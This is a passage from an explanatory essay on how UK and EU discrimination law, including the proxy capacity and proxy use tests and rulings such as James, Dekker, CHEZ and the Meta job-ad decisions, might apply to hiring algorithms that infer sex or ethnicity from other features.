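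Tom's claim is strongest if the company added a parity constraint. The company chose the constraint to change the rates for men and women, and may have given up accuracy to do so. Training may also have met the constraint by giving weight to features that were useful only because they revealed sex. Kroll and colleagues can reply that the company acted before it scored anyone, and Pauline Kim can reply that the model classifies nobody. But the Court wrote in *Ricci* that Title VII expressly disclaims "outright racial balancing", and a demand for equal rates looks like the equivalent for sex.

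A looser constraint would be easier to justify if the company tied it to a measured error. The original gap was 150 recommendations. If the company can show that unequal territories account for 100 of them, it has evidence for reducing the gap to 50, but not for eliminating it. Once it knows the effect of the territories that precisely, it can correct the sales records directly and may not need a constraint.

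## What changes where the law does not require intent?

Anna's main difficulty in the United States is that nobody at the sales company meant to mark her down for being a woman. That would matter much less if she had applied to an office in London or Amsterdam. EU and UK law prohibit direct discrimination, which means treating a person less favourably, on grounds of a protected attribute, than someone else in a comparable situation. *Algorithmic discrimination*, a set of lecture slides by the barrister Aislinn Kelly-Lyth (2025), compares this with disparate treatment in US law, which requires either intention or an explicit classification. Direct discrimination requires no intention and covers biases that the decision-maker doesn't know about.

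A good reason is generally no defence either. In 2009 a majority of the UK Supreme Court found that a Jewish school had directly discriminated by race when it gave priority to children it recognised as Jewish through their mothers, although its motives were religious. Lady Hale said that "the law admits of no defence". Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, think machine learning researchers have missed this point because they rely on US law. There are exceptions for genuine occupational requirements, and employers may sometimes justify direct age discrimination. Accuracy is not an exception. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU Court of Justice stopped insurers from setting premiums by sex, even though sex helps predict claims.

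Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, arises when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The company can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. It can therefore argue that it needs the model if the deduction for women's clubs is indirect discrimination, but if the deduction is direct discrimination, the company loses even if its predictions are better as a result.

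### Free swimming at pension age

Mr and Mrs James were both 61 when they went to a swimming pool run by Eastleigh council. The council gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so she got in free and he paid 75p. The Court of Appeal ruled for the council, reasoning that it had acted to help pensioners and not because of anyone's sex.

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords reversed that decision by three votes to two. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the council's motive and purpose were irrelevant. The test was whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex. He would not have had to pay if he had been a woman, because women of 61 swam free.

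A US court might have reached the same result by reading the two statutory ages into the council's rule, which would make it a facial classification like the one in *Manhart*. But the Lords did not need to find that the council had adopted a policy about sex. It was enough that the council had used a statutory criterion that sorted people by sex, even though its purpose was kind.

British judges have since explained *James* by saying that pension age "exactly corresponds" with sex. Weerts and colleagues take this to mean that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute, but not everyone with the attribute has to be disadvantaged. The council lost even though men over 65 swam free. The match is exact only among people of the same age, since a woman of 50 also had to pay.

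The veterans' preference in *Feeney* would not meet this strict test, because the law also disadvantaged many men. A British court would probably call the case indirect discrimination, but Massachusetts would still have had to justify the preference.

### Criteria that the EU Court could not separate from an attribute

Elisabeth Dekker applied to teach at a Dutch youth training centre in 1981 and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee thought she was the best candidate, but the centre rejected her because its insurer would not reimburse the cost of her leave and the centre could not afford a replacement. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU Court held that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy. The centre's finances were no defence, and it did not matter that no man had applied for the job. This was so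 even though most women are not pregnant at any given time, just as most women in Anna's case belong to no women's club.

The EU Court has applied similar reasoning to benefits reserved for married people in countries where same-sex couples could not marry. In *Maruko* (2008), it held that refusing a survivor's pension to a man's registered partner would be direct discrimination based on sexual orientation if national law put such partners in a position comparable to that of spouses.

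The Court of Justice of the EU has sometimes accepted a looser link between a rule and a protected characteristic. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. But it said a ban on only *conspicuous, large-sized* signs could be, because some religions require their members to wear something large, such as a headscarf. Weerts and colleagues note that this goes beyond the British test, since a ban on large signs also applies to an employee wearing a large political badge.

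### Electricity meters and a birthplace

The European case closest to the Southside postcode example is *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company normally put its meters at a height of 1.7 metres, but in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa it put them at six or seven metres, too high for customers to read. The company said it did this to prevent tampering and illegal connections. A local shopkeeper who was not Roma complained.

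The EU Court held that she could bring the claim, because the practice affected her alongside her Roma neighbours. The practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents. The Court left that question to the Bulgarian judges, but pointed them to the company's statements that Roma were responsible for most illegal connections, and to its failure to produce evidence of the tampering.

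So the company could discriminate directly even if some residents were not Roma. The company's own reasoning would connect the district with ethnicity, and such reasoning is hard to find in a model that only learned that people from Southside had lower ratings.

Two years later, the Court took a narrower view of a correlated criterion in *Jyske Finans* (2017). A Danish finance company required extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU and a few other countries. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, had to provide it, but his partner, who was born in Denmark, did not. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. It said that a person's country of birth does not by itself place them in an ethnic group, because one cannot presume that each state has only one ethnic origin.

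*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) concludes from these cases that the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination is contested and that the Court has not drawn it consistently. A developer cannot tell whether a feature is legally safe just by measuring its correlation with a protected attribute.

### Two ways for an algorithm to discriminate directly

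*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, first published in 2022, argues that lawyers had been too quick to classify biased algorithms as indirect discrimination. It starts from two kinds of direct discrimination that British and EU law already recognise. In the first, the criterion is inherently discriminatory, like pension age in *James*. In the second, the criterion looks neutral, but the protected attribute influenced the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not.

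A model that never receives a protected attribute can still fall into the first category if it uses a feature, or a combination of features, that the law treats as inseparable from that attribute. Sargeant and Magnusson agree that deleting the attribute does not avoid liability. They add that UK law does not generally ban knowing or considering a protected attribute. Liability depends on whether the attribute was the reason for worse treatment, so treatment parity is neither required nor enough to avoid it.

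The second category is harder to apply to software, even to a model that copies the decisions of a recruiter who unconsciously underrates women, because judges decide such cases by asking what went on in somebody's mind. Weerts and colleagues, who include all three people who made the original argument, say the case law offers no clear test that could be applied to a machine. They therefore concentrate on inherently discriminatory criteria.

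### Proxy capacity and proxy use

Weerts and colleagues propose testing whether a feature or combination of features is inextricably linked to the protected attribute (*proxy capacity*), and whether the model relies on that feature or combination in a way that leaves the person worse off (*proxy use*).

They think courts test capacity by looking for a deterministic relationship, although judges have never put it that way. A claimant should be able to say that the criterion would not have applied to her but for the attribute. For example, a pregnant woman would not be pregnant if she were a man, and Mr James would already have reached pension age if he had been a woman.

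They illustrate this with the Adult census data, in which one column records a person's relationship to the head of the household.

| Relationship to householder | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Any other | 13,863 | 12,932 |

The column as a whole is only moderately informative about sex, with mutual information of 0.271 on a scale where 1 is taken to mean that two variables are interchangeable. But the values "husband" and "wife" reveal sex almost perfectly, because the words themselves refer to it. An overall measure would not show this, which is also why Sharma judges a feature by its most revealing value.

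The data also contain 23 people born in Laos, all recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept this as an inextricable link. The sample is tiny, and after *Jyske Finans* it would be hard to argue that a person's race determines their country of birth.

To test whether a model uses a feature, an expert can change the feature and see whether the score changes. The influence has to be significant, though it need not be the main cause. It must also be a reason for the treatment and not just part of the background. In a British case, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship broke down. She argued that if she had been a man, she would not have been in the relationship and so would not have lost her job. She lost because the tribunal found that the breakup was the reason for her dismissal.

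### From one revealing word to twenty weak clues

Anna passes both tests if her chess club admits only women. The deduction for membership would not have applied to her but for her sex, and without it she would have had an interview. She does not have to show that anyone chose the deduction or noticed it, and the company cannot defend it by proving that it helps predict sales.

The company's best answer is to find a man who also lost points. T. Reed, who coaches a women's chess team, might lose five points because the model reacts to the same word. The deduction would then no longer affect only women, and a strict British judge might call it indirect discrimination. I don't think that should defeat the claim, because the word still refers to sex, and *WABE* shows that the EU Court can accept an imperfect match between a criterion and a protected group. Reed may also have a claim of his own,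 because the EU directive forbids less favourable treatment "on grounds of sex" without specifying whose, while Title VII refers to "such individual's" sex. But *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* warns that the Court might treat Amazon's recruiting tool, on which Anna's case is based, as indirect discrimination.

Now suppose the form contains no such word, and the model marks people down for a combination of twenty fields, such as hobbies, course titles and sentence length. It marks down 900 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men. None of the fields is inseparable from sex, and the combination fails the exact correspondence test because it also applies to 100 men. It is hard, too, to say what an applicant's hobbies and sentences would have been if she had been born male.

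A combination of features can be more strongly linked to a protected attribute than any single feature is. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither attending the school nor being over fifty reveals a person's sex, but everyone over fifty who attended may be a man. They suggest searching for such "complex proxies" by training a second model, of the same type as the first, to predict the protected attribute from the features.

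An expert who tries enough combinations will find some that match a protected group by chance. Suppose the expert tries 10,000, each of which picks out ten applicants from a pool that is half female. If none is related to sex, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking only women, so about ten will do so by luck. A claimant would need to check the match on new applicants and explain why it exists. It is not yet clear how complicated a combination the courts will accept.

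Proxy use is also harder to prove here, because the expert has to change twenty fields to what they would have been for a man. Weerts and colleagues compare this with photographs, in which skin colour affects many pixels at once. Knowing which pixels the model is sensitive to does not show whether its output depends on skin colour or on something else about the face.

An applicant might do better to use an experiment like Karvonen and Marks's to argue that the model inferred her sex from the fields and used it in its decision. Weerts and colleagues allow for this argument, since they say a model can discriminate directly without meeting their two tests. But a European court, like an American one, would first have to treat something inside a model the way it treats a manager's belief.

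### Where should direct discrimination stop?

*The Reason Why*, a paper on indirect discrimination, describes the divide between direct and indirect discrimination as "vivid" in principle, because direct discrimination is about treatment and indirect discrimination is about impact. But if courts loosen the link required for direct discrimination too much, indirect discrimination may have little left to cover, which is also the problem with a purely causal reading of Title VII. For example, if a history of segregation made postcode inseparable from ethnicity, a company could not justify using postcode even to estimate travel times.

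Requiring an exact match avoids this, but the result then depends on small details. If the model deducts points for "maternity leave", *Dekker* suggests direct discrimination. If it deducts the same points for any gap of six months, those affected will include men who were ill or travelling, so the claim becomes one of indirect discrimination.

Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue that direct discrimination occurs when the discriminator treats someone adversely and regards that person's protected attribute as a factor in favour of doing so. Indirect discrimination occurs when the discriminator instead acts in a way that disproportionately disadvantages a group with the attribute. They reject two common ways of drawing this distinction: by whether the discrimination is intentional, and by whether a rule singles people out by a protected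 attribute or looks neutral.

This account would exclude Anna's claim unless a model can regard something as a reason, since nobody at the company regarded her sex as a reason to mark her down. The result would be the same for the postcode and the twenty fields. But the account is hard to reconcile with *James*, because the council does not seem to have regarded being a man as a reason for charging. It may describe what sets a prejudiced manager apart better than it describes the law Anna would rely on.

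A company that escapes a direct discrimination claim still has to justify its model. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thinks a model's predictive accuracy will often be enough, because the company can say no human method works as well. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, replies that an accurate model can reproduce workplace inequality. If biased managers promote men faster, a model that predicts promotion will favour men and look accurate. She argues that courts could ask employers to explain why the model's features are appropriate, and that employers should use a less biased system if one is reasonably available and equally accurate.

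Tom, who lost his interview when the company equalised its recommendation rates, also benefits from the absence of a defence. In the school case, Lord Phillips said that a policy directly favouring a racial minority discriminates against everyone outside that minority. An openly lower threshold for women would therefore need a specific exception for positive action. If the company instead used a model trained for parity, it might avoid a direct discrimination claim if the features the model penalised also led some women to lose their interviews.

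### Finding out why the model decided

Even where the law does not require intent, it is still necessary to identify the ground of a decision. Kelly-Lyth reports that scholars consistently name the opacity of algorithms as the main obstacle to bringing claims.

In Europe, once a claimant presents enough evidence to suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. The EU Court has held that an employer's failure to explain why it hired someone else can count as evidence. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

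How much information that means is still disputed. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, writes that three EU Court rulings in 2023 and 2025 limited what private credit agencies may do with people's data and strengthened the right to an explanation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a decision in four cases about what the credit agency Schufa must disclose about its scores for October 21, 2026. Even a full explanation of a score might list the twenty fields without revealing that together they indicate a person's sex.

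### What courts and equality bodies have found

In an early ruling in 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered a bank's refusal to give a man credit for online purchases. The bank had scored him by gender, first language, age and place of residence, without looking at his income. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman. The tribunal found discrimination on several grounds together and ordered the bank to stop. It objected to judging him entirely by other people's behaviour, much as the US Supreme Court did in *Manhart*. But the bank's scoring model used protected attributes as inputs, so the case does not show how the tribunal would rule on a model that did not.

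In December 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, found indirect discrimination in the system that the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders. Riders lost points if they missed a shift they had booked, even if they were on strike. *Counterfactual fairness*, a study of the case, reports that the system did protect riders' scores when they had an accident at work or the platform broke down. The court therefore regarded ignoring other reasons for absence as a deliberate choice, so ignoring relevant information was part of what the company had done wrong.

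More recent rulings concern how Meta's advertising system chooses which Facebook users see a job advertisement. On February 18, 2025, the Dutch equality body found indirect sex discrimination, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the system had shown advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women. The equality body thought that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm. France's equality body reached a similar conclusion later that year, and RAIBL's *French watchdog challenges meta's job ad algorithm* also lists that case as indirect discrimination.

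The Dutch body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, may be reluctant to go further. It advises employers that an algorithm discriminates directly if it selects on a protected attribute itself, and indirectly if it selects on a criterion that looks innocent. That leaves little room to treat selection on a combination of features inextricably linked to a protected attribute as direct discrimination, although a feature such as membership of a women's club does not look innocent.

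These rulings support the view that a company can be liable in Europe for an algorithm's effects without intending them. They do not establish the broader argument of Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, because none of the courts found direct discrimination by a model that had to infer the attribute from other data. When Sargeant and Magnusson wrote, no reported UK judgment had examined algorithmic discrimination in a setting like the Finnish one.

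Legislators have not settled the question either. *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (Lorch and Streitbörger, 2026) criticises a draft reform of Germany's equality law for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. It describes a delivery company that locked a Black rider out of his work account because its facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Such software makes more mistakes with groups that are rare in its training data, but it also fails to recognise some white riders. So under the exact correspondence test, he would probably have to claim indirect discrimination, and the company could argue that it had no other practical way to check who was using the account.
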